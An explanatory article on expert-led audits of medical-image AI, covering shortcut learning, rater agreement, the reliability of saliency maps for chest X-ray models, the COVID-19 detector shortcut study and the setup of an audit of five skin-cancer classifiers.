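# Auditing AI models whose behaviour takes domain expertise to interpret

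## What an audit by domain experts involves

An audit of an AI model is a systematic study of what the trained model relies on and where it fails. People carry one out to judge whether to trust the model, and in some fields they need a specialist to do it. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant, and it labels one patient's mole malignant. An engineer with access to the model can work out which pixels pushed it towards that label, such as a patch at the left edge of the mole and some of the skin next to it, but cannot tell whether they are a sound reason for it. The patch may be an irregular network of pigment, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign of melanoma, or it may be a shadow or a few hairs. A dermatologist could probably tell these apart at a glance, but has no way of finding out which pixels mattered.

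Pathologists face the same gap with models that read tissue slides, as do physicians with chatbots that give medical advice and chess grandmasters with programs that outplay them. These people are all domain experts, meaning people trained in the field the model works in. This kind of audit applies both their knowledge and the engineer's to the same model.

### From an image to a decision

A classifier receives a digital image as a grid of numbers that encode the colour of each pixel. A neural network, the type of model used in almost all recent medical-image AI, passes these numbers through a series of layers. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington (DeGrave, 2024), gives the usual picture, in which early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones respond to shapes and combinations of shapes, and the last step converts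 the result into a probability of disease. Partway through this process, the model represents the image as a list of numbers, which researchers call its embedding. The individual numbers in an embedding may not correspond to anything a dermatologist has a word for.

Older medical software did not have this problem. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the M1000 ImageChecker, a program for screening mammograms. DeGrave recounts that its developers programmed it to find two patterns: clusters of at least three bright spots, which suggest calcium deposits, and lines radiating from a common point, which suggest a mass. Radiologists could read those rules, even if they disagreed with them. A neural network learns statistical patterns from examples, without anyone writing down the rules.

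The output for a mole might be 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which a mole counts as malignant. This mole would count as malignant with a threshold of 0.5 but benign with one of 0.8. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but also sends more healthy people for a biopsy, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Researchers who want to set aside a developer's choice of calibration report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a test set holds two melanomas, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless moles, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The melanoma scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a melanoma and a mole (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about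 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues chose AUC for their study of skin-cancer classifiers because they wanted to examine what happens inside the models, whatever calibration the original developers had picked. The study appeared as a 2023 preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

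### Shortcuts and external tests

A high AUC doesn't show how the model achieved it. Developers usually split one collection of labelled examples at random, train the model on one part (the training data) and test it on the rest. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show why this test can mislead. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same positions. When the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

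At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A random split reproduces every regularity of the training data in the test data, so all three rules score equally well, and only data that break the regularity can distinguish them.

A shortcut is a pattern, such as position here, that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces shortcuts in medical images to how staff acquire the images, scanner artefacts, imbalances in the patient population and hospital workflows. For example, if surgeons mark suspicious moles with ink before photographing them, the ink will predict cancer in the photographs without being a sign of it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel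 Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists skin markings among the visible shortcuts and adds that networks can also exploit cues that are not obvious to humans. Such cues are a problem for any method that relies on a person to name what has changed in a picture.

Some patterns a model relies on are neither clearly valid nor clearly spurious. Brown spots on the skin around a mole can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. Deciding whether a model should rely on such spots takes medical judgement.

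The standard defence against shortcuts is an external test, which runs the model on data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital with different cameras and patients. If that hospital does not mark moles with ink, a classifier that relied on ink will do worse there.

### The three parts of an audit

Medical auditing in the broad sense covers much more than the reasons for a model's outputs. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a process that begins with what the system is for and what harm it could do, and ends with a plan for reducing the risks. Developers, users and domain experts can all take part. The paper counts a correct output as an error if it came from a clearly flawed process, because such a process makes future errors likely. A classifier that gets an inked melanoma right because of the ink has made an error by this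 standard, although its accuracy figures will not show it.

To find failures like that one, an audit by domain experts combines an explanation technique, annotation by the experts, and tests in several contexts.

The explanation technique connects the model's output to something a person can look at. A saliency map is a heat map that marks the regions of an image with the most influence on the prediction. A counterfactual image is a real image altered just enough to change the prediction. Other techniques work on the embedding. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An auditor who has only the technique is in the same position as the engineer. A heat map centred on the mole doesn't show whether the model relies on its colour, its border or its pigment network, because all three are in the same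 place. Liu and colleagues rate such tools as useful for exploring errors but weak on their own for assessing risk.

In annotation, experts study the explanation technique's output and record the attributes they see. An attribute is a property of an image that an expert can name, such as darker pigmentation or visible hair. With only the photographs and the model's answers, experts would have to guess what the answers were based on, and would quite likely name what they would have relied on themselves. Even with a good explanation technique, they can record only what they have words for. DeGrave and colleagues concede that human biases may have kept their analysis from uncovering patterns peculiar to AI.

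Testing in several contexts means repeating the work on other datasets, other kinds of image or other models. Without it, the auditor may mistake quirks of one collection of photographs for general features of the model's behaviour. Tests are not enough without explanations, because a fall in AUC at a new hospital could come from missing ink, a different camera or rarer diseases, and the AUC alone doesn't show which. A steady AUC doesn't rule out shortcuts, because, as DeGrave warns, they can persist from one data source to the next. For example, if both hospitals ink suspicious moles, a model that relies on the ink will still do well on the external test.

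### Measuring agreement between raters

Annotation turns expert opinion into data, so an auditor needs to know how far the opinions coincide. The raw percentage of agreement flatters the raters, since two people who answer at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two dermatologists sort 100 lesions into benign and malignant and agree on 80. If each had tossed a fair coin, both would have said "benign" a quarter of the time and "malignant" another quarter, which gives a chance agreement of 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, meaning the dermatologists achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

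A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Negative values mean agreement is worse than chance, according to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. According to *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, researchers generally regard 0.6 or more as substantial, but the interpretation depends on how common the positive rating is. For example, if both dermatologists call 90% of lesions benign, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the same 80% actual agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11.

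Auditors can also treat the model as one of the raters and compute its kappa with each expert. A high kappa means that the model and the expert sort the images alike, though they may do so for different reasons.

### Four weaknesses of earlier work

DeGrave and colleagues remark at the end of their discussion that four problems may have undermined earlier analyses with explanation techniques: too few samples, room for bias, no expert involvement, and examining models in only one context. They do not count how many studies had each problem, though other researchers have done some of that counting. The list is useful for judging audits, including the one by DeGrave and colleagues.

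Small samples are common. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) reviewed papers on explainable AI and found that one in three evaluated its method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. If an undesirable attribute matters in 5% of a dataset's images, three images drawn at random will miss it 86% of the time (0.95³), whereas 100 images will miss it less than 1% of the time. Choosing the three images for clarity makes a miss even more likely. An audit meets the requirement if it examines enough images, selected by a stated rule, to report how often each attribute matters across the dataset. Rarer attributes need more images, so no single number is right for every audit.

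What raters know can bias their answers. A dermatologist who knows which of two pictures the model scored as malignant is likely to find something malignant in that picture. Blinding prevents this by hiding any information that could steer the raters. Auditors should also shuffle the order of the images and have the raters work independently. The wording of the task can also introduce bias. A ready-made list of attributes nudges experts towards what its compiler expected, so they should at least be free to add their own. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations that simply asked people whether they found an explanation explainable, or compared it with a clearly worse alternative. Such questions make a favourable answer almost certain.

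There is strong evidence that most research on explainable AI does not involve experts, though the exact share is uncertain. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a study with human participants in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for telltale phrases, so they will have missed papers that mention participants only in the body. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in one in five of a much smaller set of papers. The true share is probably well above 0.7%, but participants are not necessarily experts. Many of the 128 studies recruited college students, a number had only two or three domain experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part. To meet this requirement, more than one person trained in the model's field must do the naming, and the paper must state their number and training. An expert's approval of the finished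 explanations is not enough. DeGrave and colleagues employed two dermatologists, which is just enough to pass.

A single context is the hardest of the four to avoid. Auditors need at least a second dataset that differs from the first in a way that matters in practice, such as the camera, the hospital or the patients' skin tones, and at least one dataset should be external. A full pass also requires explanations and annotation in each context, because the AUC alone shows whether performance holds up on the new data but not whether the model still relies on the same reasons.

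Few audits will fully meet all four requirements, mainly because experts' time is scarce. The dermatologists who worked with DeGrave and colleagues needed about half an hour for 20 pairs of images. At that pace, reviewing 100 pairs for each additional model or dataset would take each expert two and a half hours.

### Auditing a model and explaining one prediction

The same explanation techniques can also tell a user why the model gave a particular answer. In an interview with UW News (2025), Su-In Lee, the senior author of the skin-cancer study, gave the example of a bank customer who applies for a loan and can see which factors led to the model's decision. An auditor of the same model would want to know what it relies on across thousands of applications, not just one customer's, and would report to the bank or its regulator.

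Specialists disagree about the value of the first use in medicine. Chanwoo Kim, a doctoral student in Lee's group, told UW News that clinicians who use a model should understand it well enough to explain to patients how it works. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article on the views of the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

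While explanation techniques remain imperfect, the case for using them to audit a model is stronger than the case for using them to explain individual results to patients. If a technique misleads at random in one image out of ten, a pattern that holds across hundreds of images will still be visible, and developers can act on it. A patient whose image is the one in ten gets a wrong explanation and has no other images to compare it with. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and co-author of the skin-cancer study, gave the example of a training set in which the melanomas happen to lie on hairy skin. The classifier might then associate hair with cancer, and developers who discover this have a chance to correct it. However, more images do not help when a technique errs in the same direction every time, so an auditor also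 needs an independent check, such as changing a single attribute in real images and measuring whether the score moves as expected from the explanations.

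## Chest X-ray models explained by saliency maps

When researchers began training neural networks on large public collections of chest X-rays, many published a few saliency maps alongside their accuracy figures. If the brightest part of a map lay over the diseased part of the lung, readers could take it as a sign that the network had learned to recognise disease. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) describes this as using maps to rationalise a model's predictions, and cites studies of knee scans and retinal photographs as well as X-rays. Researchers tested whether the maps were reliable only later.

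### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most popular ways to make saliency maps. The 2016 paper *Grad-CAM* introduced it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The grids shrink from layer to layer. DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network that many chest X-ray researchers use, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions each.

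To explain a prediction of pneumonia, Grad-CAM takes the network's raw score for pneumonia, y, and computes its gradient with respect to every number in these last feature maps. The gradient measures how much the score would rise if that number rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z positions of feature map k gives the map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero:

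L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

The last step enlarges this small grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour.

Suppose a network had only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position over the lower lung, the maps have values of 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the position lights up. Over the shoulder, the values are 1 and 5, so the total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5. This is set to zero, and the shoulder stays dark.

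This calculation limits what the map can show. Each of the 49 positions covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels, so a small object and its surroundings often share one colour. Setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the diagnosis. Most importantly for an audit, the sum combines 1,024 patterns into one number per position, so the map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to.

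Other methods compute gradients back to the pixels, which gives finer maps. The plain gradient method shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation also computes gradients for each pixel but discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images running from a blank baseline to the real X-ray.

### A few chosen examples

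*CheXNet* (2017), an influential paper on a pneumonia detector, used a predecessor of Grad-CAM that takes the weights from the network's final layer instead of computing them from gradients. The paper presents the maps as showing the most important features for each prediction, and gives several examples.

Later papers followed the same pattern, even when their examples were mixed. For *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020), a radiologist reviewed the model's predictions. In one X-ray, the model correctly identified a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but the map highlighted the wrong place. This should have raised the question of what the model was relying on, but the paper moves on to a better example and concludes that the results show potential for clinical use. *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in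 Chest X-rays* shows maps for one abnormal X-ray from each of two test sets. One map highlighted a patch of lung outside the area that experts had marked. The paper treats this as a benefit because a sensitive model would prompt radiologists to look again, but by that reasoning a map could never be evidence against the model, wherever the highlighted patch fell.

Some groups had a standard to compare their saliency maps with. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compares its maps with boxes that a radiologist drew around the disease. It reports good agreement overall, but presents only selected images as evidence.

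Sample size matters as much as the standard. Suppose a network relies on a letter at the edge of the film in 10% of images. The probability that five random images are all unaffected is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With 100 images it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. An auditor needs 29 images for a 95% chance of including at least one affected image, and more to estimate how common the problem is. A random sample of 100 will usually contain between 4 and 16 affected images, which is enough for a rough estimate.

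These figures assume that the examples are chosen at random and that someone looking at an affected image will notice what is wrong. If an affected image is half as likely to be chosen for the paper as an unaffected one, the chance that none of the five examples is affected rises from 0.59 to 0.76.

Machine-learning researchers in general had the same habits. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a survey by Nauta and colleagues, covers 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, and 58% included some quantitative evaluation. The share with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around a fifth. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or roughly 16 papers, about 5% of the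 total.

Nauta and colleagues also distinguish whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, from whether it is correct, meaning that it reflects what the model computed. Papers that evaluated only one property of their explanations often chose agreement with existing knowledge, which is closer to plausibility. If a model relies on a bad reason, its map should look implausible, so a method that always produced plausible maps would be useless for finding that reason.

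### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests a map's correctness by destroying what the model has learned and seeing whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned.

The researchers ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the maps after each step. They did this with an image classifier called Inception v3 and with smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. The network could memorise these labels with more than 95% accuracy, but on new images it did no better than guessing. An X-ray equivalent would be a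 network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses. Its maps could not show where it had detected disease, because it would not have learned to recognise disease.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially when weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients, the sign of each pixel's importance became unrelated to the original almost at once. But the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so someone looking at the map would not have noticed that the network was broken.

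Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image and has no training. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. Outlines in a photograph usually coincide with the object, so a method that mostly traces edges will seem to have found the reason for the prediction.

Passing such a test is a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the network and still misrepresent it. Failing may not be conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images and the task. In one experiment, each image contained a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object decided the label, and looked clearly different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation,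 which had failed the original test, passed this one. The likely reason is that an image with a single object has little else for a map to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

A chest X-ray has many places to look, but the ribs, heart and diaphragm are in roughly the same positions in every X-ray. Results from photographs of birds may therefore not carry over to X-rays, so researchers had to repeat the tests on them.

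### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of X-rays, 10,675 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 for pneumonia. Pneumothorax was outlined exactly, while pneumonia was marked with a box. The researchers checked whether the maps matched these locations and repeated the test with random weights. They also measured whether two separately trained networks gave similar maps, first with the same design and then with different ones.

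The location test treated every pixel as a case to classify. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of pixels inside the outline that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two over all brightness thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. An ordinary AUC would overstate the maps' accuracy, because nearly all pixels lie outside the disease and are easy to classify correctly.

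The study included two useful comparisons. One was a network trained specifically to locate the disease. The other was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same picture for every patient.

| What locates the disease | Pneumothorax (AUPRC) | Pneumonia (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
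| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method to beat the average outline on either collection. Remembering where pneumonia usually occurs would have served a reader about as well as the Grad-CAM map, or better.

XRAI then failed the random-weights test on both collections. Its maps for a network with random weights resembled the original maps more than the maps of two different patients usually resembled each other. XRAI had matched the radiologists best, yet its maps were among those that depended least on the model, which is a strong argument against judging maps by how sensible they look. Guided backpropagation passed on both collections, although it had failed on photographs, and plain gradients failed on pneumothorax but passed on pneumonia. These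 results support the argument that the outcome depends on the data, so a pass on one kind of image can't be assumed to hold for another.

The maps also differed between separately trained networks. Arun and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical images. On pneumothorax, two networks trained specifically to locate the disease produced outputs with a similarity of 0.976, while the saliency methods ranged from 0.176 to 0.643. This is weaker evidence against the maps than the random-weights test, because two networks may reach the same diagnosis by different routes, in which case their maps should differ. Still, an auditor can't assume that a description of one trained network will hold after the developer retrains it.

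None of this was obvious to clinicians. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation.

In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists on a wider range of diseases. Their team was led by Pranav Rajpurkar, the first author of the CheXNet paper. They tested seven methods on ten common conditions, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating the disease. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* adds that the comparison covered several network designs and that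 Grad-CAM, though still worse than the radiologists, did better than the other six methods.

Neither comparison establishes why a map misses the disease. The method may have misrepresented the network, or it may have correctly shown that the network relies on something else. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube. Doctors insert one to treat a pneumothorax, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and much of the tube lies outside the outline of the disease. A faithful map of that network would highlight the tube and score badly. The location tests do show that nobody should use saliency maps as a substitute for a disease locator, but finding out whether the method or the model is at fault requires an edited image.

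### The COVID-19 detectors

The best-known audit of this kind concerns networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many groups published such networks in 2020, often with near-perfect results. DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reviewed the papers and noticed that several prominent groups had taken their X-rays of people with COVID-19 from one source and their X-rays of people without it from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would then predict the disease perfectly. As Janizek explained in Allen School (2021), a network trained on such data can learn to recognise the dataset without learning anything about the disease. They published their study in 2021 as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

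The researchers built two datasets. Dataset I imitated the earlier papers' datasets. It combined 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, all without COVID-19, with 408 images collected from scientific publications and websites, of which 312 showed patients with COVID-19. Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays came from the same region of Spain, although the negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

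They trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset, then tested each model on new images from the same dataset (the internal test) and on images from the other dataset (the external test).

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing on data from elsewhere. The second did slightly better on its internal test and worse on its external one, so taking all the images from one region did not solve the problem.

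The researchers ruled out some possible causes of the drop. Nine other network designs showed the same drop, including three that other groups had built for COVID-19, and simpler models did not reduce it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the images from publications might have shown more obvious disease.

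They then used saliency maps to look for the shortcuts. They made the maps with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that compares the X-ray with many real X-rays instead of one blank image. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right. Maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Apart from the lungs, radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

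A second technique generated counterfactual images by making X-rays from the positive source resemble those from the negative source, and vice versa. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but the images also gained or lost laterality markers and changed in shading at the borders. These changes showed the researchers which differences were available in the data, and the saliency maps suggested which of them the networks used.

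To check, the researchers edited the X-rays. In one pair of images, they swapped the laterality markers. This raised the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive patient, the swap reduced the predicted odds by a factor of nearly 300, although the network still classified the image as positive. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which almost never had as large an effect. In another image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive X-rays, and the predicted odds rose by a factor of several hundred.

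The researchers drew random samples of images because relying on two striking examples would have repeated the weakness of the earlier papers. They swapped markers in ten positive and ten negative images and moved the shoulders in another 20 negative images. In each experiment, the edit had a larger effect than the average random patch in all 20 images. These samples are small but large enough to show that the effect was widespread.

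That makes it harder to explain why the earlier groups missed the problem. DeGrave notes that they typically published one to three saliency maps each and reported no shortcuts. If a network relies on markers in 80% of its images, there is less than a 1% chance that none of three randomly chosen maps will show it. So either the published maps were unrepresentative, the methods failed to show the shortcuts, or the people reading the maps did not recognise them. The developers of COVID-Net, one of the best-known detectors, published three images made with their own explanation method. That method was not publicly available, so DeGrave, Janizek and Lee could not tell which of these reasons applied.

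The researchers removed the text by cropping every X-ray to its central 75%, then retrained the network. The external AUC did not improve, probably because the network could use other differences, such as the position of the shoulder blades. They had more success with a third dataset, which drew its positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals over the same period. Although it was only a twentieth of the size of Dataset II, training on it raised the external AUC from 0.70 to 0.80, with little difference between internal and external results. Even then, the saliency maps showed some reliance on shortcuts.

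Radiologists had very little part in the audit. The researchers used published knowledge of where COVID-19 appears in the lungs, and the labels in some checks came from radiologists' notes. In the acknowledgements, they thank one physician for insight into interpreting COVID-19 on X-rays. No panel of radiologists examined the maps, and nobody measured agreement between independent readers. The audit still worked because anyone can recognise a letter L in the corner of an image or a shoulder in the wrong place. It revealed much less about what the networks relied on inside the lungs. When the generated images showed cloudier lungs, the researchers concluded only that networks can learn genuine signs of disease. A radiologist might have been able to say which signs these were, and whether they pointed to COVID-19 or another lung disease.

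### Explanation or validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that medicine should stop expecting explanations to create trust in AI. They accepted that explanation techniques can describe how a system behaves in general, but wrote that explanations for a single patient are unreliable or superficial. Even the brightest region of a heat map contains both relevant and irrelevant information, and clinicians tend to assume that the model used the information they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, testing whether the model works on the patients who will depend on it.

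The evidence from chest X-rays supports much of this. Saliency maps failed simple tests of correctness, located disease poorly and gave false reassurance about COVID-19 detectors. An external test first showed that something was wrong with those detectors, without using any explanation technique. The external AUC alone would have been enough reason for a hospital not to buy one.

An external test can show that a model fails, but not why. Developers need to know the cause to choose between new labels, X-rays from more hospitals and a different way of picking the negative cases. In the COVID-19 study, only the edited X-rays showed that the laterality markers and the position of the shoulders affected the predictions.

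The same study contains a possible example of a shortcut that survives an external test. In both main datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee retrained their networks to predict a patient's sex from the X-ray, and the networks learned this easily, with an AUC above 0.98 even on external images. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use sex to improve its predictions on both datasets without detecting an infection. The researchers did not prove that their detectors did this, but they concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

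Supporters of validation could reply that editing an image and measuring the effect is a form of validation, and that the saliency maps only suggested what to edit. That seems right, and suggesting edits is probably the best use for the maps. Ghassemi's later support for explanations in auditing suggests that the disagreement is mostly about explanations used in patient care.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by building networks whose explanations are exact. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) divides each X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one separately, and averages the scores. The map displays these scores, so it shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Trained on 223,414 X-rays, the model had almost the same AUC as an ordinary network of the same type (0.907 against 0.908).

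Wienholt and colleagues then compared the maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn on 668 other X-rays. The hit rate, the proportion of cases in which the brightest point falls inside the outline, averaged 0.485 for the new model and 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. Four years after Saporta's comparison, Grad-CAM's brightest point still fell outside the outline more often than inside it. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* nevertheless says that Grad-CAM and its predecessor are widely used because they are simple and practical.

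The brightest point on the new model's map also missed the disease in just over half of the cases. Since the map is exact, those misses suggest that the most influential patch often lay outside the disease, which an auditor would want to investigate. The comparison with Grad-CAM is less clear because the two maps explain different networks, and some of the difference may come from what each network relies on. Like other saliency maps, the new model's map also doesn't show what the model detected in each patch.

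## Five skin-cancer classifiers: the audit procedure

DeGrave, Cai, Janizek, Daneshjou and Lee used counterfactual images in their 2023 audit of five skin-cancer classifiers because a saliency map cannot separate a mole's colour from its border or pigment network. A generative network altered the image of each lesion until the classifier's output changed, and two dermatologists recorded the differences. These included both accepted warning signs and attributes of doubtful medical relevance.

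### What saliency maps showed

The researchers tried saliency maps first. DeGrave describes three methods: Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP and expected gradients, which the team had used on the COVID-19 detectors. KernelSHAP, which hides many combinations of image regions to work out each region's average effect on the score, took about an hour of computing per image. From all three, the team learned only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and the methods did not fully agree even on that. Counterfactual versions of the same lesions suggested that redness, darker pigment and a greater number of colours raised the score. The published comparison covers three lesions and one classifier, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

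In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Lee accepted that finding the influential region is enough for many uses, but considered dermatology different because its attributes can overlap and appear as textures and tones. Some attributes are not confined to one region. If a classifier responds to a pink tint across the whole photograph, a faithful map would be bright nearly everywhere, and a reader could not tell whether the classifier was responding to the tint or to something else that fills the picture.

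### The five classifiers

The auditors needed each classifier's weights, not just its scores, because training the generative network required computing how the score would change with every pixel. Several developers of prominent systems declined to share their weights. The audit therefore covers only classifiers whose weights were available, though the five range from academic models to apps that anyone could install.

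| Classifier | Origin | Training images | How the auditors obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic copy of a well-known 2017 classifier, with the same design and training data | Dermoscopic and clinical | Downloaded ready to use |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; a later version gained approval in Europe | Clinical | Converted from public weights |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unpublished | Extracted from the Android app |
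| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unpublished | Extracted from the Android app |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Dermoscopic | Retrained |

Dermoscopic images are taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and makes its deeper layers visible. Clinical images come from an ordinary camera. Four of the classifiers predict melanoma, while DeepDerm predicts malignancy in general.

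The auditors moved all five models into one software library, PyTorch, and compared the converted models with the originals on 1,000 images. Most of the difficulties came from steps that have no useful gradient. Scanoma rounds its internal numbers to a limited set of values so that it can run quickly on a phone. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the generator can't learn from it. The auditors used a standard workaround called fake quantization, which keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient. The converted model's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's. ModelDerm adjusts the contrast of each colour channel before classifying an image, and the auditors replaced this step with a smoother approximation (correlation 0.96).

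The converted SSCD network reproduced the original's outputs exactly. But in the app, the user draws a box around the lesion, which the app then stretches into a square. The auditors instead cropped the centre of the image, as they did for every other classifier. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.92 with the original pipeline's scores, depending on what the auditors assumed about the user's box. They accepted this difference because they were studying the network, not the whole app.

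The audited version of SIIM-ISIC differs most from its original. The competition winner combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of the photograph, or 720 evaluations per prediction. Training a generator against all 90 networks would have taken too much computation, so the auditors trained three networks of the winner's main type on the same data at a lower resolution. They kept the eight copies, which meant 24 evaluations per prediction. The smaller version had an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation, compared with 0.985 for the winner. Findings about the smaller version apply to this style of classifier, but they apply to the winner only by inference.

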